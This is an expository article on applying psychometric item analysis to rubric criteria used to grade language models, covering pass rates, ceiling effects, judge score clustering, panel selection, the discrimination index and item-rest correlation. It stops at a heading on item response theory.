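# Checking whether evaluation criteria separate language models: score distributions, ceiling effects and the removal of uninformative rubric items

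## What a rubric criterion measures and why some criteria say nothing about which model is better

A rubric is a list of requirements for grading a piece of work, usually with a number of points for each. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays and practical exams, and in the past few years researchers have also used them to grade the output of large language models. Each requirement is called a criterion, or an item in test development. Item analysis uses the scores of a group of test takers to work out which items separate strong test takers from weak ones. When the test takers are language models, many criteria fail to do this. If every model satisfies a criterion, every total goes up by the same amount, so removing the criterion wouldn't change the ranking.

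### How rubric grading works

A judge, either a person or (more often) another language model, reads a model's response to a prompt and grades it against one criterion, either as pass or fail or with a mark on a short scale. The response's total is the sum of the points for all the criteria it satisfies. *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of how to generate rubrics automatically, follows this procedure and gives the judge one criterion at a time. The open-source grading framework *Autorubric* (2026) makes a separate call for every combination of judge and criterion, so three judges and four criteria require twelve calls. Separate calls help prevent the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality influences the marks for the others.

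Suppose someone asks four models, "My father takes warfarin and has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it makes bleeding more likely. A rubric for this question might have four criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a warning that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.75 |
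| Offers paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| Includes advice to seek emergency care if the headache followed a blow to the head | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.25 |
| Answers in English | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

The first three criteria determine the order of the models. The last one adds a point to every model's total, so it does not change the differences between them. It is a constant criterion, meaning that every model in the panel (the set of models whose responses are used to test the criteria) gets the same verdict on it. One response per model is far too little for a real decision, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands.

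Some of these problems come from how criteria are worded. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gives its expert annotators rules for writing criteria. No two criteria may penalise the same error, and together they must cover everything in a perfect response. A requirement that joins two conditions with "and" becomes two criteria, because a response that meets only one of them has no clear verdict. The judge works only from the rubric text and the response, so each criterion must include the facts needed to check it. For example, a judge can check "Offers paracetamol" as written, but would need to know the pharmacology to check "Offers the right alternative".

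### Pass rate, difficulty and discrimination

The pass rate of a criterion is the share of responses that satisfy it. Educational testers call this number "item difficulty", which is confusing because a higher value means an easier item. *Understanding Item Analyses*, the University of Washington's guide to the reports from its test-scoring software, defines item difficulty as the percentage of students who answer correctly.

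A ceiling effect occurs when scores cluster at the maximum, so they cannot show differences above that level. If half a class gets 100% on an exam, the exam cannot rank those students. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that every model scores near zero, so the scores cannot show which model came closest. Rubrics for capable models are prone to ceiling effects if their criteria only catch outright mistakes. The Arabic benchmark adopts the principle from earlier work that criteria should distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, as well as correct responses from incorrect ones.

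ETS, the American organisation behind many admissions tests, defines discrimination in its *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* as a question's power to separate high-ability from low-ability test takers. For a rubric criterion, discrimination is how strongly the verdict depends on the quality of the model that wrote the response.

Hambleton and Jones (1993) stress in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory and Their Applications to Test Development* that an item's pass rate and discrimination both depend on who takes the test. An able group raises pass rates, and a mixed group tends to give higher discrimination than a uniform one. A criterion can therefore be called uninformative only for a particular set of models. "Answers in English" separates none of the four models above, but it would separate them from a small model that often replies in Chinese.

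### The arithmetic of a pass/fail criterion

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If a share *p* of the responses pass, the mean score is *p*. Each passing response lies 1 − *p* above the mean and each failing one lies *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is then

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at either end. There is a more concrete way to see the same quantity. A criterion splits a pair of models when one passes and the other fails. With *n* models and one verdict each, the number of pairs it splits is *n*²*p*(1 − *p*). Twenty models make 190 pairs:

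| Pass rate *p* | Variance *p*(1 − *p*) | Pairs split, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At a pass rate of 0.95, one model out of twenty fails the criterion. The criterion separates that model from the other nineteen but does not distinguish between the models in the remaining 171 pairs. A pass rate of 0.05, where one model passes and the other nineteen fail, has the same variance.

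The ideal share of correct answers on a multiple-choice question is somewhat higher than one half, because guessers get some questions right. The University of Washington guide reproduces figures that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1952, which put the ideal at 70% for questions with five options and 85% for true-false questions. Free-response questions have no options to guess among, and Hambleton and Jones note that the statistical models for them can drop the term for guessing. The target for a rubric criterion is therefore closer to one half.

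A pass rate near 0.5 does not guarantee that a criterion separates models. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at the same criterion. If one passes nine times and the other once, the pooled pass rate is 0.5 and the criterion separates them very well. If each passes five times, the pooled pass rate and the variance (0.25) are the same as before, but the criterion does not separate them at all. A judge who graded by tossing a coin would produce the second pattern. Variance sets an upper limit on how much a criterion can separate models. Measuring how much it does separate them requires methods that account for which model passed, such as item-rest correlation and item response theory.

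### Discrimination, reliability and validity

Separating models is one of three equally important properties of a good criterion, and a criterion can have any one of them without the others. People easily mistake a criterion that separates models for a good one.

Reliability, for a rubric criterion, mostly means that different judges, or the same judge on a second reading, reach the same verdict on the same response. ETS calls this scoring reliability or inter-rater reliability. "Answers in English" is about as reliable as a criterion can be, but it doesn't separate models. A total score can also be reliable when some of its parts are not. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean writing rubric to compare essays by language models with essays by Korean students. It reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, of .821 for the total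 score, but only .231 for natural Korean phrasing and .405 for creativity of content.

Such coefficients can be low for a criterion near its ceiling even if the readers almost always agree. The coefficient compares the differences between essays with the differences between readers, and the differences between essays are tiny when nearly every essay gets the same mark. For "answers in English", where the marks do not vary at all, the coefficient is zero divided by zero. Percentage agreement is more useful in these cases.

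The Korean study also shows that a criterion whose scores barely vary within one group can still separate that group from another. Two formal criteria with near-ceiling scores accounted for about eight points (44.7%) of the 18.35-point gap between the language models' essays and the students'.

Validity concerns what people conclude from the score. Following the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, Lane (1999) defines it in *Validity Evidence for Assessments* as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Item statistics cannot establish this. As the University of Washington guide warns, following a 1973 textbook by Mehrens and Lehmann, they compare each item with the total on the same test, so they show only whether the items are consistent with one another. Finding out whether the items measure the right thing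 requires evidence from outside the test. Teaching notes from the University of Delaware add that even when an item discriminates and has no visible defect, the most important question is whether it measures an important learning outcome.

Some further invented criteria for the warfarin question show how the three come apart:

- "Runs to more than 300 words" is perfectly reliable and might separate models well, if the stronger ones happen to write more. Length is not medical quality.
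- "Sounds like an experienced doctor" could have discrimination alone. Judges would disagree over single replies, yet across a thousand replies the stronger models might pass more often, and the patient would be no safer for it.
- "Fits the advice to this patient's circumstances" is probably what a doctor would care about most. Judges may well split on it, and all the models may pass about equally often.

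A strict psychometrician could fairly object to the last example, because verdicts that judges cannot agree on do not support any interpretation. The criterion is valid in its aim, but someone would have to make it more precise before its scores were very useful.

### From item analysis to language-model rubrics

The practice of discarding items that don't separate people comes from a time when separating people was the main purpose of testing. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, explain that much of the early large-scale testing was used to select personnel for the military and industry, so the tests evaluated differences between individuals. Schools adopted this perspective along with the tests. The statistical tools already existed, since Francis Galton had introduced the correlation coefficient in 1888 and Charles Spearman had applied it to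 test scores in the early 1900s.

Item analysis dates from the 1930s at the latest. J. P. Guilford covered it in his 1936 textbook *Psychometric Methods*, and in 1939 Truman Kelley published on how to choose the high-scoring and low-scoring groups whose answers testers compared item by item. Comparing two groups was a shortcut. Clauser and colleagues report that a single correlation coefficient could take hours or days to calculate with slide rules and mechanical calculators. Software has removed that labour, but the routine was much the same when Hambleton and Jones described it in 1993. Test developers tried the items on a sample that resembled the intended test takers, computed difficulty and discrimination, and deleted items that missed the statistical cut-offs.

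For some years, evaluations of open-ended answers from language models offered little to analyse in this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this changed. Early evaluations were mostly holistic, giving each response one overall score. Analytic rubrics then divided quality into dimensions and scored each separately. Atomic rubrics reduced every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether a response does something, not how well. In one well-known example, the medical benchmark HealthBench, the survey reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

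Numbers this large make item analysis possible and also hard to avoid, since nobody can inspect 48,562 criteria by eye. *Autorubric*, for example, explicitly takes its default settings partly from educational testing and psychometrics. According to the University of Delaware notes, however, item analysis is of limited use for performance assessments (tasks such as essays or demonstrations), because these usually have too few items to provide a separate total to compare an item with. This limitation still applies to HealthBench, which has plenty of data overall but averages just under ten criteria per conversation, not much more than a teacher would have had for such an assessment.

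### Two uses of a rubric

What to do with a flat criterion depends on what the rubric is for. Educational testing has a pair of terms for the two main possibilities. In ETS's definitions, *norm referencing* gives a score its meaning from the performance of a group, typically from the test taker's position in it. *Criterion referencing* compares each test taker with a fixed standard, and any number of them may reach it. (The word "criterion" here means the standard itself, and has nothing to do with an entry in a rubric.)

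A rubric used to compare models has to spread their scores out in the range where the choice lies. Hambleton and Jones contrast a scholarship test, which needs items that most candidates fail, with a test for allocating a few special-needs places, which has to discriminate among the less able. Likewise, someone choosing between the best available models needs hard criteria, while someone looking for the cheapest model that can do a simple job needs easier ones, on which the weak candidates differ.

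The second kind of evaluation checks whether a model meets a standard. A hospital that wants to deploy a chatbot has to know whether its answer includes the warning about bleeding, regardless of whether a rival product's answer does too.

Advice on item analysis often seems to conflict because it leaves the intended use unstated. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* tells instructors not to reuse items that more than 90% of students answer correctly, because the concept is probably not worth testing. The University of Washington guide, again following Mehrens and Lehmann, cautions that very easy and very hard items are often necessary to cover the content of a course. Hambleton and Jones specify the use when they say that an extreme pass rate marks a poor item, at least in norm-referenced tests. If all four models had included the bleeding warning, the person ranking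 them could drop that criterion without changing the ranking, while the hospital would have good reason to keep it. Whoever runs the analysis should decide whether the rubric serves the person ranking the models or the hospital before looking at the pass rates.

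## Collecting the scores and reading the distribution of each criterion

The most useful format for calculating pass rates is a long table with one row per verdict and columns for the model, prompt, response number, judge, criterion and result. All the calculations below regroup these rows, so it is best to keep every row and not average any results in advance.

Suppose a team tests 12 models on 20 prompts, takes 3 responses to each prompt from each model, and has 3 judges check each response against 8 criteria. This produces 720 responses and 17,280 verdicts. Each criterion gets 720 responses if the same 8 criteria apply to every prompt, but only 36, three from each model, if each prompt has its own criteria, as in HealthBench. In that case, the team can get more responses per criterion only by adding models or taking more responses from each model to each prompt.

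### Repeated responses and repeated readings

Having a model answer the same prompt again shows how much its responses vary, and having a judge score the same response again shows how much the judge's scores vary. A good trial includes some of both.

Scores often vary more between a model's attempts at the same task than between judges of the same attempt. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), four judges scored 792 runs of models working on biology tasks. The average standard deviation was 5.3 points between judges scoring the same run and 8.7 points between attempts by the same model at the same task. A trial with a single response per model would have missed the variation between attempts, however many judges it used.

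Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 judgements on up to 42 systems per public prompt set, with nine judges scoring each response three times on a 0–5 scale. The repeat readings make it possible to distinguish random variation in a judge's scores from real disagreement between judges about a response. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte duplicates because the service relaying the calls cached earlier replies, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies because their length limit left no room for reasoning, and about 15% of the systems' own responses hit a length cap. It is worth checking for duplicate, empty and truncated outputs before computing any statistics. A missing verdict should stay missing in the table, because recording it as a fail lowers the pass rate.

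Judges should come from different model families. Anand compared five open-weight judges and found that, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Running the same judge through two providers added almost no independence. Three judges is a sensible minimum, since two are too few to assess a single criterion.

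Extra prompts cannot replace extra judges. In Anand's model, the error variance of a system's average score is

σ²(system × prompt) / *n*ₚ + σ²(system × judge) / *n*ⱼ + σ²(system × prompt × judge) / (*n*ₚ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(noise) / (*n*ₚ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ),

where *n*ₚ, *n*ⱼ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of prompts, judges and repeat readings. More prompts shrink every term except system × judge, which is a judge's steady preference for particular systems. A thousand more prompts graded by the same judge would leave that preference in place.

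### Choosing the model panel

A criterion's pass rate and discrimination depend on which models are tested, so the choice of panel can determine whether the criterion appears to separate models. If eleven models in a panel of twelve always pass a criterion and one very weak model always fails it, the pass rate is 0.92 and the criterion separates 11 of the 66 pairs of models. It may also correlate well with the total score, since the weak model fails most other criteria too. Without that model, the criterion separates no pairs.

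When the systems in a panel are nearly equal, almost everything shows little difference between them. Across Anand's full set of systems, which ran from 2024 models to the current frontier, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat prompts, and 19.2% on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard. With only ten current frontier models in the panel, the shares fell to 2.8% and 15.7%. Anand had also used the responses of only five systems to choose a third set of prompts for their power to separate systems. The share for that set fell from 16.6% to 1.9%.

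Similar scores can also be correct when the models are nearly equal. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that no rubric can spread out the scores of models that do not differ. The range of models in the panel also affects statistics that people treat as properties of the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability coefficients depend partly on how much the graded responses vary in quality, so a panel of nearly equal models can make a good judge look unreliable.

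The panel of models should cover the range of ability relevant to the decision, with several models at each level. Someone choosing between the best available models gains little from adding a small model from three years ago. If the panel includes one, rerunning the analysis without it is easy and shows which criteria no longer separate the remaining models.

Different settings of one model do not count as different models. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and the prompt configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench.

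### What small samples allow

Suppose 16 models each give one response and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)¹⁶. That chance equals 0.05 when *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17, so the true failure rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

If a criterion has a known pass rate of 95%, the chance that it looks constant because every model passes is 0.95⁵ = 77% with five models and 0.95¹⁶ = 44% with sixteen.

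| Responses, all of them passes | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance that a criterion with a 95% pass rate looks constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 16 | 17% | 44% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |

These figures assume independent responses, and ten responses from one model are not the same as one response from each of ten models. If the 16 models give ten responses each and all 160 pass, the bound on the average failure rate of those 16 models drops to 1.9%, but this is little evidence about other models. If one model in twenty always fails the criterion, a random panel of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no such model, no matter how many responses each one gives. Conclusions about other models therefore require a larger panel.

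In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the number of models affects how many questions count as saturated. The paper counts a benchmark question as saturated when the strongest reference models all answer it correctly on their first attempt, and it varies the number of these models from three to eight. Of the 200 science questions in its sample, 146 still counted as saturated with eight models. The other 54 counted only under a looser rule.

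A report that calls a criterion "constant" should always include the count, such as "passed by 16 of 16 models, one response each". With fewer than about 60 independent responses, a constant score is only a reason to inspect the criterion more closely.

### Pass/fail or graded scales

A graded scale could separate two responses that both pass, but it also gives the judge more ways to be wrong. *Autorubric* reports a test of Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on the one pass/fail criterion, factual accuracy. On the four graded criteria, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time, but came within one step 85–93% of the time. The gap in exact matches is partly because it is easier to match a label when there are two options than when there are several. The test also had only one pass/fail criterion,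 which is too few to show whether judges are generally less accurate on graded scales.

Anand reports that in a small pilot with five systems and one judge, a checklist separated the systems roughly four times worse than a single overall score from 0 to 5, so a checklist that is easy to apply can still miss important differences between systems.

A graded criterion usually needs only a short scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use long-term memories, tested scales of 5 to 10 points with three judges on 30 samples. It adopted 5 points as a compromise between expressiveness and consistency, and used 3 points where the outcome was simply failure, partial success or success. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six language models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed best with the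 people on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the number of available steps does not explain the result. The best scale also varied between benchmarks.

### How judges bunch their scores

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much language-model judges' scores cluster. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 judges rate each response separately, ten times, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8. The rejected responses did not score much lower, and their average scores from two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, were between 7 and 8.

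Scores this close together produce many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and a higher or equal score in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. By the same calculation, 69% of pairs were ties for InternLM2.5 20B.

Moving to a ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 27.1%, but not all of the new distinctions were accurate. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 percentage points, and outright disagreement rose by 4.3 points. Scores also varied between repeat readings, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

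If the judge's software exposes probabilities, ties can be broken with little extra work by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts 60% of its probability on a 4 and 40% on a 5 would usually print a 4, but its weighted average is 4.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that these averages matched or beat printed ten-point scores at picking the better response, by up to five percentage points on average.

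These were open models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Today's judges are stronger, but their scores still bunch together. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to the Arena-Hard prompts. On a 0–5 scale the mean was 97.4% of the maximum, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher. When they changed only the range of numbers the judge could use, the mean fell to 93.3% on a 0–10 scale and to 88.3% on an unusual scale running from 0.3 to 0.7. Across six benchmarks and twelve other ranges, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from their value on the 0–5 scale. The share of answers at the top score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, and the scale should stay the same throughout a trial.

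Judges' scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale or towards both ends. In *MAGIC* (2025), an essay-grading study, the model Gemma 3 12B kept close to the middle of the scale, while human graders used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites other studies that found scores compressed towards the centre. The judge in the *Autorubric* test leaned towards the extremes. The pattern seems to depend on both the judge and the task, so evaluators have to check the scores in each trial.

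### Variation between models and within one model

For a pass/fail criterion, the first figure to check is each model's pass rate, because the pooled rate does not show which models passed. The share of variance between models then measures how much the models differ.

Suppose four models each give ten responses to one prompt. The table below has two criteria, both with a pooled pass rate of 0.6.

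| | Criterion X | Criterion Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passes out of ten (models A, B, C, D) | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 7, 6, 6, 5 |
| Variance of the four pass rates | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| Average variance within one model | 0.211 | 0.261 |
| Variance of pass rates expected from luck alone | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Estimated variance between models | 0.046 | 0 |
| Share of variance between models | 18% | 0% |

The variance of the four pass rates is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, 0.6, divided by three (one less than the number of models). For X, this is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.067. The variance within each model is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that model's pass rate, multiplied by 10/9 to correct for the small sample. The overall within-model variance is the average of these four values.

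Four identical models would still get slightly different pass rates by chance. The variance expected from chance is the within-model variance divided by the number of responses per model, or 0.211 / 10 = 0.021 for X. Subtracting this from the observed variance of the pass rates leaves 0.046 as the estimated variance from real differences between the models. These differences account for 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.211), or about 18%, of the variance in a single verdict.

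The pass rates for Y differ by less than chance alone would produce, so the subtraction gives a negative number, which the analyst records as zero. Someone looking only at Y's pass rates might have ranked model A above model D, even though four copies of the same model could easily have produced those rates.

The 18% share is low because it describes a single verdict. Averaging ten responses per model cuts the noise variance to a tenth, so about two-thirds of the variance in X's pass rates (0.046 out of 0.067) reflects real differences between models. The same reasoning applies to the 4.5% that Anand found on MT-Bench, where the remaining variance also includes differences between prompts and between judges. With only four models, all these estimates are rough, and one unusual model can change them a lot.

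The calculation works the same way for graded scores, with the variance of each model's scores in place of *p*(1 − *p*). If the trial covers many prompts, every model should answer the same ones. Otherwise a model that gets easier prompts will look better than it is.

### The 15% convention from health questionnaires

For a graded criterion, the usual summary is a histogram of scores for each model, together with the share of responses at the top score. Health researchers have a convention for how large that share may be, because a patient who already has the maximum score on a questionnaire cannot show improvement at the next visit. McHorney and Tarlov (1995), in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, compared five health questionnaires that doctors might use to follow individual patients. They proposed that a questionnaire meets the standard if 1–15% of respondents get the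 best or worst possible score, and fails if more than 15% do. On one of the five, the SF-36, the share at the top ranged from 1% to 56% across its scales.

*Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (Terwee et al., 2007) includes floor and ceiling effects in a general set of criteria based on existing guidelines and consensus within the research group. Researchers still use the 15% limit. For instance, *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish* reports a floor effect for a sleep question on which 23.1% of children had the lowest score.

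The 15% limit doesn't work for single rubric criteria, mainly because they have so few possible scores. A pass/fail criterion always has at least half its responses at one extreme, so it would always exceed the limit. Even on a five-point scale, an even spread puts 20% of responses at each end. The Turkish sleep question has five levels, so its 23.1% is only slightly more than an even spread would give. *The Swedish RAND-36*, a study of another health survey, deals with this by applying the 15% limit to scale totals and a 50% limit to individual questions. The 50% limit still doesn't help with pass/fail criteria, because they always reach or exceed it.

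The convention also assumes that respondents represent some population, such as patients with back pain. The models in a panel are picked by hand, and adding three weak ones can lower the share with the top score from 20% to below 15% without any change to the criterion.

A large share of top scores may also be accurate. *Calibrating ADL-IADL scales to improve measurement accuracy*, a review of scales that measure how well older people manage everyday tasks, notes that 20% of people aged 95 and over need no help with basic tasks. A scale that gave fewer than 15% of them the top score would raise doubts about what it measured. Ayasse and Bocell, in *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options?*, likewise treat clustered scores as a problem only when the response options fail to cover the range the test is supposed to measure.

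The 15% limit is more reasonable as a prompt to look closer when it is applied to the total score of a long rubric, but counting only perfect scores can still miss most of the ceiling effect. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, on a questionnaire about anti-clotting treatment, found 10.3% of patients at the maximum of 75 points, which is within the limit. But 43.1% scored above 69, so close to the maximum that the questionnaire could not have detected an improvement in any one of them. The equivalent check for a rubric is to count the models whose totals are so close to the maximum that a real improvement could not be distinguished from noise.

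### Common shapes and what they suggest

When all the scores are at the top, the criterion may be easy for this panel or the judge may be lenient. Plotting a separate histogram for each judge helps to distinguish the two. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the scale, while the Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10. If only a Qwen3 judge had been used, the solutions would have looked almost equally good. If every judge gives top scores, the criterion is probably easy, though the judges may all miss the same errors. Each model's pass rate is still worth checking, because a pooled rate of 0.98 across ten models can hide one model at 0.80.

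Scores that are all at the bottom suggest that a criterion is too hard or requires something the prompt never asked for. The pass rate will rarely be exactly zero, because judges sometimes pass responses that lack the required element. The judge examined in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. At that rate, a criterion that no response satisfies would still show a pass rate of about 10%. The errors were also unevenly distributed, with 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. When few responses pass a criterion, those responses are worth checking by hand.

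Two clusters of scores are the best result if some models are nearly always in the high cluster and others nearly always in the low one, because the criterion then separates them well. If every model has responses in both, the split may come from the prompts or from chance. The judge can also create the clusters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale that allowed half points. Several graders marked 15 of the essays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of these either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so the problem would show in a histogram of the scores but not in the explanations.

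The hardest distribution to interpret is one in which nearly every response gets 4 out of 5 on a graded criterion. The models may be equally good, or the judge may give a 4 by default to anything without an obvious fault. The mean doesn't help here, but the scores other than 4 can. Suppose ten models give 20 responses each, and 180 of the 200 responses get a 4, 12 get a 5 and 8 get a 3, for a mean of 4.02. If eleven of the 5s come from the same two models and most of the 3s come from two others, the criterion carries some information about which models are better. If the 5s and 3s are scattered across all ten models, it carries almost none.

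## Measuring how well one criterion separates models

When nearly all scores on a criterion are the same, the few that differ show whether it still favours the better models. Discrimination statistics measure this by comparing each model's result on the criterion with an estimate of its overall quality, usually based on its scores on the rest of the rubric. The two simplest statistics need only a spreadsheet. Item response theory needs more models, but it also shows at which level of ability a criterion separates them.

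### The discrimination index

The oldest measure compares the two ends of the ranking. Rank the models by total score, take a group from the top and an equally large group from the bottom, and subtract one pass rate from the other:

*D* = pass rate of the upper group − pass rate of the lower group.

If 90% of the upper group's responses pass and 50% of the lower group's do, *D* is 0.40. A value of 1 means every response from the upper group passes and every response from the lower group fails. A value below zero means weaker models pass the criterion more often than stronger ones.

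Smaller groups at the extremes differ more in ability, but their pass rates are based on fewer test takers. The usual convention of putting 27% of the test takers in each group comes from Truman Kelley's 1939 paper. Kelley assumes that ability follows a normal curve and that passing the item depends only weakly on ability. If each group holds a share *q* of the test takers, the gap in average ability between the groups is proportional to φ/*q*, where φ is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The sampling error of *D* is proportional to 1/√*q*. The best group size therefore maximises the ratio of the gap to the error, φ/√*q*, which is 0.555 at 10%, 0.626 at 20%, 0.636 at 27%, 0.630 at 33% and 0.564 at 50%. Groups of a quarter or a third work almost as well as 27%.

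The most widely copied thresholds come from Robert Ebel's textbook *Essentials of Educational Measurement*, which rates an index of 0.40 or more as very good, 0.30–0.39 as reasonably good, 0.20–0.29 as marginal, and anything lower as poor enough to reject or revise.

These thresholds suit a class of students better than a small panel of models. In a panel of 12, each 27% group has three models. With one verdict per model, *D* can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 (or the same values below zero), so no criterion can be "marginal", and one changed verdict can move a criterion from poor to reasonably good. More responses per model give finer steps, but the result still depends on only six models. Extreme pass rates also limit *D*. If one model in a panel of 20 fails a criterion and each group has five models, *D* cannot exceed 0.20, even if the model that fails is the weakest.

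### Item-rest correlation

The discrimination index ignores the models in the middle. The item-rest correlation uses all of them. It is the ordinary correlation, across models, between the result on one criterion and the total on all the other criteria. For a pass/fail criterion with one verdict per model, it simplifies to

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *M*₁ is the average rest score of the models that pass, *M*₀ is the average rest score of those that fail, *s* is the standard deviation of the rest scores and *p* is the pass rate. If each model has several responses, its pass rate takes the place of the single verdict, and the ordinary correlation formula applies.

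The table shows invented results for eight models, A to H, on six criteria worth one point each. The verdicts run from A on the left to H on the right, and 1 means a pass.

| Criterion | Verdicts, A to H | Pass rate | Item-total correlation | Item-rest correlation | Item-rest correlation without C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 11111111 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| C2 | 11111100 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
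| C3 | 11110000 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C4 | 11000000 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| C5 | 00101011 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.67 | (dropped) |
| C6 | 00000000 | 0.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The figure for C2 is based on each model's rest score, which is its total points on the other five criteria. The rest scores are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The six models that pass C2 average 2.33 and the two that fail average 2.00. The standard deviation of all eight rest scores is 0.66, and √(0.75 × 0.25) is 0.43, so the correlation is (0.33 / 0.66) × 0.43 = 0.22.

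A criterion has to be left out of the total it is compared with, because otherwise it partly correlates with itself. The item-total column uses totals that include the criterion. With only six criteria, this raises C2's correlation from 0.22 to 0.67 and makes C5's look mildly negative when it is strongly negative. With a hundred criteria, the difference would be small.

The correlation is undefined for C1 and C6 because their verdicts don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. Some software reports this as zero. It is better to list these criteria separately, since "every model got the same verdict" and "the verdicts vary but are unrelated to quality" are different problems.

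C5 is inverted. The four models that pass it (C, E, G and H) average 1.75 on the other criteria, and the four that fail it average 3.25. It also makes C2, C3 and C4 look worse than they are. With C5 in the rubric, G and H gain a point that A and B miss, and the eight totals bunch together at 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Without it, the totals are 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and C2, C3 and C4 rise to 0.52, 0.71 and 0.52. Deleting every criterion below 0.30 in a single pass would have removed C2 and C4 along with C5, leaving only one criterion that separates the models. It is safer to deal with the worst criterion first and then recalculate.

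The discrimination index works poorly on the same data. With C5 included, three models tie for the two places in the upper group and three tie for the two in the lower group, so the index for C5 can be anywhere from −1 to 0 depending on how the ties are broken. Without C5, the groups are A and B against G and H, and C2, C3 and C4 all get a perfect 1, although they split the panel at quite different points.

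C5 looks like the bad criterion only because the others outnumber it. If the rubric had C3 and three copies of C5, each copy would have an item-rest correlation of 0.87, and C3 would have the negative one, −0.50. A negative value is therefore a reason to read the criterion and some of the responses before deciding what to do with it.

The pass rate limits how high the correlation can go. If the rest scores follow a normal curve, the maximum is about 0.80 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.58 at 90% and 0.47 at 95%. A correlation of 0.30 is therefore unremarkable for a criterion that half the models pass but rather good for one that nearly all of them pass. A fixed cut-off penalises easy and hard criteria, whose low variance already limits their influence on the ranking.

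The estimate is also very imprecise in a small panel. With eight models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. With 66 models, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.7.

When each prompt has its own short rubric, as in HealthBench, the rest score can be the model's total over all the other prompts. This measures the model much more steadily, if the prompts test roughly the same thing.

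### Item response theory

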